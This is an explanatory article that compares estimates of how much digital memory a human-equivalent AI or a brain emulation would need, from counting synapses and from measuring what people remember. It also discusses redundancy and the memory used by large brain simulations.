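# How Much Memory Human-Equivalent Intelligence Needs, and Whether Redundancy in the Brain Lowers the Figure

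## Bits, synapses and three meanings of memory size

The memory requirement of human-equivalent intelligence is the amount of digital storage a computer would need to do what a human mind does. Nobody can read out the contents of a brain, so researchers estimate the figure indirectly, mostly from the number of connections between brain cells or from how much people remember.

Estimates of memory size range from about 125 megabytes to 95 petabytes, a difference of more than 700 million times. (A gigabyte is a thousand megabytes, a terabyte a thousand gigabytes and a petabyte a thousand terabytes.) The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult has learned around 10^9 bits, or about 125 megabytes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes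 of information or less, and later raised this limit to 100 gigabytes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the general abilities of a person.) AI Impacts (2015), a group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, gives 10 to 100 terabytes. Nowinski calculates in *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) that a full record of the brain's connections could take as much as 95 petabytes.

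Part of that gap comes from disagreement about the brain, but a good part comes from estimating different quantities. Landauer estimated how much a person has learned, while Nowinski estimated how much memory it would take to record which cells each connection joins and where.

### Neurons, synapses and bits

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end close to other neurons, which they influence through junctions called synapses. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving cell's voltage up or down.

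The size of that push is the strength of the synapse. It changes with the past activity of the two cells, and estimates of the brain's memory usually assume that these changes store what is learned, which is a simplification. Neurons also change how readily they respond to their inputs, and new synapses grow while old ones die, as Joe Carlsmith notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In an artificial neural network, the usual counterpart of a synaptic strength is a parameter, a number that training adjusts.

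A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a part of a machine or brain can be in any of n equally likely, distinguishable states, it holds log2(n) bits, because log2(n) is the number of times n must be halved to reach one. A part with 8 states therefore holds 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions identify its state. A part with 256 states holds 8 bits, or one byte. The number of bits need not be whole. A part with ten states holds about 3.32 bits, so three such parts hold slightly less than ten bits. Together they have 1,000 possible combinations, while ten bits allow 1,024.

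Both conditions in that definition affect the number of bits. If a part has two states but is in one of them 90% of the time, reading it gives an average of 0.47 bits instead of 1. Reading errors also limit how much information a smoothly varying strength can hold. If the strength can take any value from 0 to 100 but each reading may be off by up to 5 in either direction, only about ten levels are reliably distinct, and the part holds about 3.3 bits however finely its strength can be set.

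The bits of separate parts add up only when the parts vary independently.

### Capacity, content and running memory

Three copies of a file of 1,000 random bits take up 3,000 bits of storage, but together they contain only 1,000 bits of information, because anyone who has read one copy can predict every bit of the other two.

The 3,000 is **storage capacity**, the most information a system could hold, in bits, given its physical states and a way of reading them. The 1,000 is **stored content**, the information the system has actually learned, measured after ideal compression. Ideal compression reduces the information to the shortest form from which all of it can be rebuilt. **Redundancy** is the use of more physical storage than the compressed content requires, here three times as much.

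Redundancy can make storage more reliable. If each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping, a single copy of the file will contain about ten errors. A reader who compares three copies and takes the majority value at each position will be wrong only where at least two copies have flipped, which happens about three times in ten thousand. The expected number of errors falls from ten to 0.3.

A system can also have far more capacity than content because it has not learned much yet. Byrnes, correcting his own estimate, wrote that he had been careless about this distinction. He gave the example of a language model with 100 billion parameters trained on a single fragment of text, which has enormous capacity but knows almost nothing. For the same reason, a figure in bits per synapse means little unless the reader knows which quantity was divided by the number of synapses. Published values for what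 one synapse could hold range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, while Byrnes's 10 gigabytes, spread over all the synapses of a brain, comes to roughly 0.001 bits each. These figures could both be true of the same brain, since the published values measure capacity and Byrnes's measures content.

**Running memory** is the memory a computer must have quickly accessible while it runs the system at the required speed. In the file example, the amount depends on how the file is used. A program that looks up one line at a time needs only one copy, which takes 1,000 bits, plus a little memory for the program itself. If three processors must read the file at once, each from its own memory, the machine needs all 3,000 bits. Running memory may also exceed both of the other quantities, since a program usually has to unpack compressed material before using it and store its working state as it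 runs.

This third quantity is the one hardware has to supply, and it can become the limit before processing speed does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes in all. A single leading graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, can do the arithmetic fast enough, but the largest memory the report cites for one is 288 gigabytes.

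Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory each second, matters as well as size. The gaming card that Byrnes took as his test case reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times in a second, but would take 100 seconds to read 100 terabytes once, even if that much memory could be attached to it. How much this limit matters depends on how much of its memory a mind consults for each thought. Byrnes suspects that people consult only a small part, and points out that we often need a hint to recall something we know well.

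### Matching a mind or copying a brain

The word "equivalent" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a machine that performs as well as a person or to a copy of a particular person's brain.

The second project is whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning one brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some level of detail, from simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either find the memory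 or report that there is none.

A copy takes a lot of memory because it has to record the wiring. In Nowinski's calculation, identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, stored as 5 bytes, and identifying one of that neuron's terminals takes another 2 bytes. A synapse has a neuron and a terminal on each side, so recording it takes 14 bytes. Adding the position and radius of both terminals raises the total to 46 bytes, while removing repeated entries can reduce the simplest version to 9. Across his assumptions about the number of synapses, the whole brain takes between 0.14 and 95 petabytes. None of these bytes directly records how strong a synapse is, the one item that most other estimates count.

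How much a copy needs also depends on how fine it has to be, and nobody knows that yet. Sandberg and Bostrom's table of storage demands begins, among the levels they could put a number on, with a map of the connections between brain regions, at 30 megabytes. A network of spiking neurons, with 10^15 connections at 8 bytes each, needs 8,000 terabytes; tracking every molecule would need some 10^14 terabytes. (The raw images from a scan are another matter again. Zanichelli and colleagues put them at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain, a zettabyte being a million petabytes, but that is a cost of making the copy and not of running it.)

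Matching human performance requires much less in principle. Carlsmith defines it by inputs and outputs. For instance, given a scientific paper, the system must produce a review as good as an average referee's within a week. It need not contain anyone's childhood memories or work the way a brain does. The brain is then one example of a system that is sufficient. Carlsmith compares the situation to planning a bridge when the only bridge one knows is an old one. By counting the old bridge's bricks, the builder learns how many are enough, but not how few would do. He was writing about computing speed, but the same reasoning applies to memory. If a copy of a brain at some level of detail can do everything the brain does, its memory is sufficient, but the minimum may be anywhere below that.

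### How many synapses there are

Any estimate that starts from the brain's hardware needs the number of synapses. No one has counted them in a whole human brain, so anatomists count them in small samples and scale up.

The most widely used synapse count covers the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Pakkenberg and colleagues put it at about 1.5 × 10^14 in a 2003 paper, whose abstract appears in *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements. They used stereology, which infers a total from systematic samples of thin slices. The same result often appears as 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, which makes 1.4 × 10^14. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* traces that version to the same paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the count.

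AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates the number of synapses in the whole brain from the 1.4 × 10^14 in the neocortex. It uses two rough proxies, volume and energy use, because AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses only about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses are proportional to energy use, the multiplier is 2.3. The two multipliers give a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.

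Some authors use 10^15 instead. Carlsmith's range runs from 10^14 to 10^15, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The upper end looks too high because it assigns thousands of synapses to every neuron, when only a minority have that many. Neurons in the neocortex do, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the neocortex has only 15 to 25% of the brain's neurons. Most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each. The cerebellum also contains Purkinje cells with up to 200,000 synapses each, but there are far fewer of them. AI Impacts found the same error in Wikipedia, which multiplied the cortical average of 7,000 synapses by all 100 billion neurons to get 7 × 10^14. Byrnes similarly objects to 10^15, which he traces to an unexplained number in a talk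 and to a calculation that rounded several quantities up at once.

Counts also differ for other reasons. Brains vary, and Nowinski cites a normal variation of more than twofold in the number of neocortical neurons alone. Every synapse belongs to two neurons, the sender and the receiver, so an author who counts both incoming and outgoing contacts for each neuron must halve the product, as Nowinski does, while an author who counts only incoming contacts should not halve it. Estimates also vary with the method used. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* multiplies volume by a density of 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre. If the cortex's grey matter fills roughly half a litre, that density implies about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex alone, twice the stereological count.

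So 10^14 is the better round number, though the true total could well be two or three times higher. That error is small when the final answers differ by a factor of several hundred million. Most of that difference must come from how much information each estimate assigns to a synapse, and whether it measures capacity, content or the size of a copy.

### Why forecasters ask

The memory requirement determines which machines could run a system with human abilities. Open Philanthropy commissioned its work on the brain to help judge when such systems might arrive, and Carlsmith warns that a computer with enough arithmetic speed would still need enough memory and bandwidth. A 10-gigabyte system fits on one processor with 288 gigabytes of memory. Storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, or about 350 such processors, and Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network would need about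 28,000.

Byrnes argues that the amount of memory needed matters for regulation, because governments could plausibly monitor systems that run only in large data centres but would find it much harder to monitor one that runs on a gaming computer at home.

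## The estimate from counting synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain's memory is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. If the brain stores what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, then a machine that records every strength as finely as the brain can distinguish them has everything the brain has learned. Making this record does not require knowing how the brain encodes a face or a telephone number, just as copying a hard disk does not require knowing what is on it. The estimate measures storage capacity, so it sets an upper limit on how much the brain has stored.

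Researchers derived a value of 4.7 bits per synapse from the sizes of synapses in a rat's brain. At that value, 10^14 synapses can store 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. Existing counts allow that the true number of synapses could be two or three times higher, which would raise the capacity to roughly 120 to 180 terabytes.

The limit holds only if nearly everything that learning changes is in the synapses. Neurons also adjust how readily they fire, but this probably adds little. There are about 1,160 synapses per neuron, which together can hold about 5,500 bits, so a neuron's other adjustable properties would have to hold thousands of bits to change the total much. Some synapses may duplicate the information in others or store none, which would reduce the brain's stored content but leave the upper limit valid.

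### Where the published figures come from

The oldest estimate, by the mathematician John von Neumann, is 2.8 × 10^20 bits, or 35,000 petabytes, which is far above any later estimate. He assumed that each of 10^10 nerve cells takes in about 14 bits a second over 60 years, or 2 × 10^9 seconds, and that the brain never truly erases any of it. Merkle (1988) pointed out in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that this is a count of the impulses that pass through the brain in a lifetime. Such a count doesn't show how much the brain stores.

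The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, took the brain to have 100 trillion synapses and supposed that each has about one byte's worth of distinguishable states, which makes 100 terabytes, or 10^14 bytes. He thought this fitted well with a separate estimate of the brain's speed. He reckoned that a computer could do the work of the retina with about a billion instructions a second, and that the brain, which is 100,000 times as large, should need 10^14 instructions a second. Computers of the time typically had one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out in a second, which again gives 10^14 bytes.

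The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The byte was a guess, and, as Moravec explains, the ratio of memory to speed reflects what computer buyers wanted. The caption of his chart shows that he also used the result to rate the smallest computer that could mimic human behaviour, but a count of synapses can only show how much memory would be enough, not the minimum needed.

The range of 10 to 100 terabytes also assumes about one byte per synapse. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* takes it from the writer Forrest Wickman, who reported in 2012 that most computational neuroscientists put human storage capacity in that range, with guesses running from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes. His arithmetic was 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at about a byte per connection. One byte would mean 256 distinguishable strengths, while 4.7 bits corresponds to 26. At one byte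 per synapse, AI Impacts' own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes. It kept the lower range because that was the common view, so the estimate reflects expert opinion, and AI Impacts could not tell whether the experts disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one stores.

The top of Wickman's range, 2.5 petabytes, matches the psychologist Paul Reber's figure in *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010). Reber starts with one billion neurons and a trillion connections, about a hundredth of the usual count. He then argues that capacity increases exponentially because neurons combine, each helping with many memories, but he gives no calculation. Combination does increase the number of possible patterns exponentially. Two synapses with 26 strengths each have 676 joint states, and three have 17,576. But the number of bits is the logarithm of the number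 of states, so each extra synapse still adds only 4.7 bits.

After the discovery of those 26 sizes, Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* (2016) put the brain's capacity at about a petabyte (10^15 bytes), and Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* (2016) reported one neuroscientist's suggestion of three to five petabytes. Neither figure follows from the measurement. Scientific American gives the number of synapses as 100 trillion, which at 4.7 bits each makes 59 terabytes. Ten times as many synapses would make 590 terabytes, which might be rounded up to a petabyte, but a full petabyte would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses.

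The "10-fold" in both headlines seems to have a similar problem. Scientists had previously distinguished three sizes of synapse, and 26 is almost nine times as many, but the increase in bits is only threefold, from 1.6 to 4.7. Tom Bartol, the study's lead author, was more cautious and told the magazine that a precise figure for the whole brain was still a long way off.

The petabyte is still in use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation a civilisation could support, gives the brain 10^15 bytes. It cites 10^14 to 10^15 synapses with 4.7 distinguishable *states* each, which confuses states with bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would hold 2.2 bits, and even 10^15 of them would hold only 280 terabytes. (The paper's main argument concerns processing speed and doesn't depend on this figure.)

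Dividing each total by 10^14 synapses gives the capacity that a single synapse would need:

| Estimate | Total | Bits per synapse (capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 35,000 petabytes | 2.8 million |
| Popular Science | 3–5 petabytes | 240–400 |
| Reber | 2.5 petabytes | 200 |
| Scientific American | 1 petabyte | 80 |
| Moravec | 100 terabytes | 8 |
| AI Impacts | 10–100 terabytes | 0.8–8 |
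| 26 strengths per synapse | 59 terabytes | 4.7 |

The highest published estimates of one synapse's storage capacity are about five bits, so none of the petabyte figures is plausible for the information stored in synaptic strengths.

### The cost of recording the wiring

A simulation needs a record of which neurons each synapse joins, as well as the synapse's strength. Identifying a neuron takes 37 bits, nearly eight times the 4.7 bits needed for the strength. If the list groups synapses by the sending neuron, each entry has to identify only the receiving neuron. For 10^14 synapses, the list still takes about 520 terabytes, most of it to record the connections.

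Many artificial networks don't need to store a separate record of which units are connected. They connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so a parameter's position in a table shows which two units it joins. This would not work for a whole brain. At most about one in 74 million of the brain's 7.4 × 10^21 possible pairs of neurons has a synapse, so a table of all pairs would be almost entirely empty.

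Compression can considerably reduce the storage needed for the wiring. The order of a neuron's list of targets does not matter, so with 1,160 targets per neuron an ideal code can save almost 9 bits per entry, which leaves about 28. Neurons also tend to connect to their neighbours. If every target were among the nearest 100,000 neurons, the same calculation would give only 8 bits per entry. Real wiring mixes short and long connections, so an ideal code probably needs between 8 and 28 bits per entry, which would put the total for wiring and strengths between about 160 and 410 terabytes.

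Nowinski's totals reach petabytes partly because he records more about each synapse and partly because he gives every neuron the same number of contacts. When he assumes 86 billion neurons with 10,000 contacts each, the cerebellum accounts for 4.8 of the 6 petabytes needed for the wiring, although most of its neurons have only a few synapses.

Whether a machine needs this wiring record depends on where the wiring came from. Moravec notes that the human genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify every connection separately. The remaining detail must come from experience or chance. A machine that only has to match human performance could use its own random connections in place of those formed by chance, but a copy of a particular brain would have to keep the originals.

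### Why a copy needs more

Copying a brain takes more memory than matching its performance because a copy has to be one particular network. If a network could be in N configurations and M of them perform well enough, specifying one exact configuration takes log2(N) bits, but specifying any one that performs well enough takes only about log2(N/M) bits.

A small artificial network shows the difference. In a layer of 20 units of the same kind, swapping any two units, together with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. The units can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so recording the actual order takes 61 bits that contribute nothing to performance. Nobody knows how large M is for a brain, so nobody can say how much of its 59 terabytes of capacity, or of its wiring, is detail of this kind.

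A copy may also have to include things other than synapses. The storage table in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap shows how quickly the total grows with the level of detail:

| What the emulation tracks | Items × bytes each | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between brain regions | 10^7 × 3 | 0.00003 |
| Connections between groups of neurons | 10^13 × 5 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^15 × 8 | 8,000 |
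| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10^16 × 1 | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 × 1 | 10^6 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 × 1 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 × 1 | 10^8 |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^21 × 1 | 10^9 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 × 31 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

The paper describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The entry for spiking neurons uses 10^15 connections, so the better count of 10^14 would reduce it to 800 terabytes. But it also allows only four bytes to identify each connection's target, which can distinguish 4.3 billion neurons, too few for a human brain. These errors matter little compared with the choice of level of detail. Going from spiking neurons to the electrical state of their parts adds only a quarter to the total, but then including the chemistry multiplies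 it by at least a hundred.

The roadmap also gives 10^9 terabytes for a full set of electron microscope images of a human brain. The size of these images does not measure how much information the brain has stored. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the images need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) some 10 to 20 nanometres wide to show synapses properly. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 voxels, or a petabyte of images at one byte per voxel. Halving the voxel width would produce eight times as much data about the same brain. A cubic millimetre of cortex has around 660 million synapses, whose strengths would fit in 0.4 gigabytes. Most of the petabyte shows the shapes and insides of cells, which researchers need for tracing the wiring.

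### Memory in the largest simulations

Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be less of a problem than processing speed. They calculated that memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years. A later emulation forecast from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where both worked, left storage out of its hardware requirements on the grounds that computers would very likely have enough. The prices in AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* support the same view. At $30 a terabyte, 10 to 100 terabytes costs $300 to $3,000, a tiny fraction of what AI Impacts expected the brain's computation to cost.

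Those prices are for bulk storage, but a simulation needs RAM. Every time a neuron fires, the computer has to look up all of the neuron's targets, which are scattered across memory, and does very little arithmetic on each. Memory can therefore become the limit before processing speed does, as in the mouse-brain estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues name the speed of the links between processors as the other main hardware bottleneck for simulating mammalian brains.

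*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of the 10^14 in a real brain. Memory size largely determined how many neurons fit on each of the 14,012 graphics processors. At 16 gigabytes per processor, the machine had 224 terabytes, or a little under five bytes for each synapse. That is less than a full address and a strength would take, but dividing the brain among processors makes shorter addresses possible, because 23 bits are enough to identify any neuron on a processor that holds only 6 million.

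The neurons in this model were simple. According to *Digital Twin Brain (2023)*, which describes the platform, each one adds up its inputs from four types of synapse, gradually leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Even so, simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reached 100 trillion synapses with the same number of neurons. The full model needs at least 4,608 of the computers that make up the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each has 576 gigabytes of memory, so the smallest machine that can run the model has about 2.7 petabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. This is the memory installed, and the synapses may use much less, since the program also stores the neurons' states and the signals in transit.

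Feng and colleagues also avoided storing the synapses. Their program sets each neuron's targets, strengths and signal delays with a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. The program can therefore discard a neuron's list of synapses and regenerate it whenever the neuron fires. They tested this on 144 computers with a model covering 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses brought it down to 21.8%.

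The method works because the synapses in the model never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they judged the biological evidence too limited to set its rules across a whole brain. Their network has 100 trillion synapses but almost no stored content, because a short program can rebuild all of it from starting numbers and a map of how strongly the regions connect. If the synapses learned, the program would also have to store every change it could not regenerate, so the memory needed would depend on how much the network had learned.

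## The estimate from what people remember

Psychologists can estimate how much a person has learned by testing what the person remembers. This approach measures stored content without counting synapses or requiring a theory of how the brain stores information, but it can only count knowledge that affects people's answers.

The best-known estimate is Landauer's 1986 figure of 10^9 bits. Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, a telephone research company. According to Merkle, he treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared the information that went in with the information that came out.

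### Landauer's method

Landauer analysed experiments, some his own, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Experimenters tested the volunteers minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which people can answer from even a vague memory. Many of the experiments also had a control group that took the test without having seen or heard the material. People can guess some of the answers, so only the difference between the two groups' scores counts as memory.

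The next step is to convert that difference into bits. Suppose that people who have never seen a passage guess a missing word correctly one time in eight, while people who read it yesterday guess it half the time. A one-in-eight chance is three bits of uncertainty and a one-in-two chance is one bit, so reading the passage supplied about two bits about that word.

Landauer then divided the total by the time the volunteers had spent studying. A reader who covers three words a second and retains two-thirds of a bit about each, for example, stores two bits a second. According to Merkle, all the experiments gave very nearly that rate, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical.

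Seventy years of 16-hour waking days contain about 1.5 × 10^9 seconds. At two bits a second, the lifetime total is about 3 × 10^9 bits, or 370 megabytes.

This calculation assumes that whatever people still remember after a few days they remember for life, so Landauer also used measured rates of loss from very long-term memory. If memories decay at a constant rate and half are gone after 50 years, a 70-year-old still has about 1.9 × 10^9 of the 3 × 10^9 bits. If half are gone after 17 years, about 10^9 remain. Only much faster forgetting would change the order of magnitude.

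Landauer also estimated the total by asking how much information people must hold to perform as well as they do. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, summarise two of these calculations. Recognising pictures as well as people do takes 10 to 14 bits per picture. Landauer also used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that storing the sound of each word takes about 30 to 50 bits. All his estimates of the total were near 10^9 bits.

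Merkle thinks that figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It could be too low because a test measures only the memories its questions cover. Memory of the reader's voice or the typeface, for example, isn't counted unless a question depends on it. The figure could also be too high. The volunteers were usually trying to learn something new, while much of an ordinary day repeats the day before, so most people probably don't keep up the laboratory rate for sixteen hours a day.

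### The 1988 exchange

Two years later, Hunter (1988) criticized the original paper in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, which appeared in the same journal, *Cognitive Science*. Landauer replied in the same issue with *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*, a title that contains his main answer.

Landauer estimated how much people have stored, which may be much less than the brain can hold. An adult who has learned 10^9 bits might have room for a thousand times more. Landauer suspected that the brain has far more hardware than its contents require.

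His reply means the estimate cannot show that synapses hold very little, or that a brain would fill up after a few hundred megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi note that, as far as they know, nobody has found the upper limit even on how many words a person could learn. But the estimate can still help answer a question Landauer raised in the original paper, how much a robot would need to know to match a person, because the answer depends on how much people have actually learned.

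### Memory for 2,500 objects

The older picture experiments did not show how much detail people remembered. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* describes two of them. People who had seen 2,560 slides for ten seconds each still scored above 90% several days later, and people who had seen 10,000 images could pick the familiar one from a pair 83% of the time. But the two pictures in a pair were usually quite different, so someone who remembered only that a photograph showed a wedding could choose correctly.

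*Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) reports a harder test. The researchers showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each, in a five-and-a-half-hour session, and asked them to remember every detail. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and had to choose the one they had seen before. They chose correctly 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They did not know in advance which objects would be tested or what the alternatives would be, so they could not have prepared by memorising one useful detail of each.

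Brady and colleagues used a model of Landauer's to convert these scores into bits. The model gives each picture a random label of b bits. People make mistakes only when a new picture has the same label as one they have already seen, and they then guess and are wrong half the time. After 2,500 pictures, the chance that a new picture's label is already taken is about 1 − e^(−2,500/2^b). Participants were wrong 7.5% of the time in the easiest condition, so this chance must have been 15%. That requires about 15,400 possible labels, or 13.9 bits, close to the 13.8 bits that Brady and colleagues report. They add two bits for distinguishing objects of the same kind and two more for distinguishing states of the same object, which makes 17.8 bits per picture.

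They describe this as an order-of-magnitude increase because the number of possible labels rises from about 14,000 to 228,000, but the information per picture rises by only 29%.

At 17.8 bits each, 2,500 pictures come to 44,500 bits. That is about 6 bits for each second of viewing, or 2.2 bits a second over the whole session, so the result is not far from Landauer's rate. But the participants took the test soon afterwards, and their memory faded even during the session. They were also watching for repeated pictures, and they caught 96% of the repeats overall but only about 80% of those that came back after 1,023 other pictures.

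The number of bits also depends on the design of the test. In this model, doubling the number of pictures adds one bit per picture if accuracy stays the same. In *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017) applied the model to children aged four and six and got about 10.4 bits per picture. They used far fewer pictures, so the lower figure does not show that children remember less about each one.

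Ideal compression would reduce the 13.8 bits to nearly 8 bits per picture, or 2.6 bits per second of viewing. To recognise a picture, a person needs to know which labels are in use, but not the order they arrived in. An unordered list of 2,500 labels needs just under 4 bits per label, and the detail adds another 4 bits per picture.

A more serious uncertainty is that the estimate may be too low. Brady and colleagues warn that the model counts labels and not the visual content of a memory. It would give the same result whether people remembered 80 of 100 coloured letters or 80 of 100 landscapes. If the memory of an object takes 1,000 bits, the participants stored about 330 bits per second of viewing, and their scores don't rule this out. The experiment supports Landauer's rate only if the information needed to choose between pictures is a fair measure of the information people store about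 them.

Later work gives some reason to think people store less than a full image. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* reports research by Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski on whether this large capacity is really visual. As the title indicates, the capacity depends on the pictures meaning something to the viewer. This makes sense if people store new things in terms of what they already know, so that someone who knows what boats look like only has to remember how a particular boat differs from others.

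### How much a language takes

Another way to check the estimate is to add up the parts of one large body of knowledge, as Mollica and Piantadosi did for an adult's knowledge of English. For each part, they estimated a learner's uncertainty at the start and subtracted the uncertainty that remains after learning.

| Knowledge | Basis of best guess | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
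| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Sounds of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 bits | 12 million | 0.55–40 million |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | Structure of 111 sentences | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | | 12.5 million | 0.8–40.8 million |

The total is about 1.5 megabytes. The estimate for word frequency comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as if they had sorted words into only four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. For grammar, Mollica and Piantadosi counted the ways to group a sentence's words into phrases. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible structures, so knowing the right one takes about 14 bits. They added up the bits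 for 111 textbook examples chosen to cover the main constructions of English.

Word meanings account for 96% of the total and are its least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treated meanings as regions in a 300-dimensional space and estimated that learning a word supplies about one bit per dimension. They took the 300 from a 1997 paper that Landauer co-wrote, so the check isn't fully independent of him. Their formula also seems to contain a mistake. It uses the logarithm of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely meanings spread, where the usual entropy formula uses the logarithm of its square. Correcting this would double their estimate from 12 million bits to 24 million, which is still within their range.

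Their lower limit for meanings avoids these assumptions. If children were born with all 40,000 concepts and only had to learn which word goes with which concept, there would be 40,000! possible pairings (the product of all whole numbers up to 40,000). Choosing the right one takes about 554,000 bits.

The result fits easily within Landauer's total of 10^9 bits. The best guess for language, 12.5 million bits, is a little over 1% of that total, and the upper limit is about 4%. Learning 12.5 million bits over 18 years takes about 1,900 bits a day. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person stores that much in 16 minutes, and about 115,000 bits in a 16-hour day. Mollica and Piantadosi left out some linguistic knowledge, such as how particular people speak and which words tend to follow which. But most of Landauer's total must be knowledge of other things, such as faces, places, events and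 facts, and their calculation cannot test that part.

Wolff's estimate is much rougher but covers general knowledge. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* explains that he assumed the everyday things people know are about equal in quantity to the things in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that they don't know. An average person would then know about as much as the encyclopaedia contains, which fits on two CDs when compressed, or up to about 1.4 gigabytes. That is 11 times Landauer's figure, but it depends entirely on the assumed equality, which nobody has measured.

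### Behaviour at ten bits a second

A limit on how fast people take in information would also limit how much they can learn in a lifetime. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance made over most of a century and found rates of around 10 bits a second. They counted how many different actions a person could have chosen in the time available, ignoring variations that made no difference to the task.

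An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The typist's fingers don't seem to limit this rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record-holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits a second.

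Memory contests are the closest match to Landauer's experiments. The record-holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 after five minutes of study, which is 4.9 bits a second. In another event, a champion studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was nearly 18 bits a second.

These rates are two to nine times Landauer's. The two results are compatible because the champions were specialists working in short bursts, and because a person can use information at 10 bits a second without remembering all of it for days.

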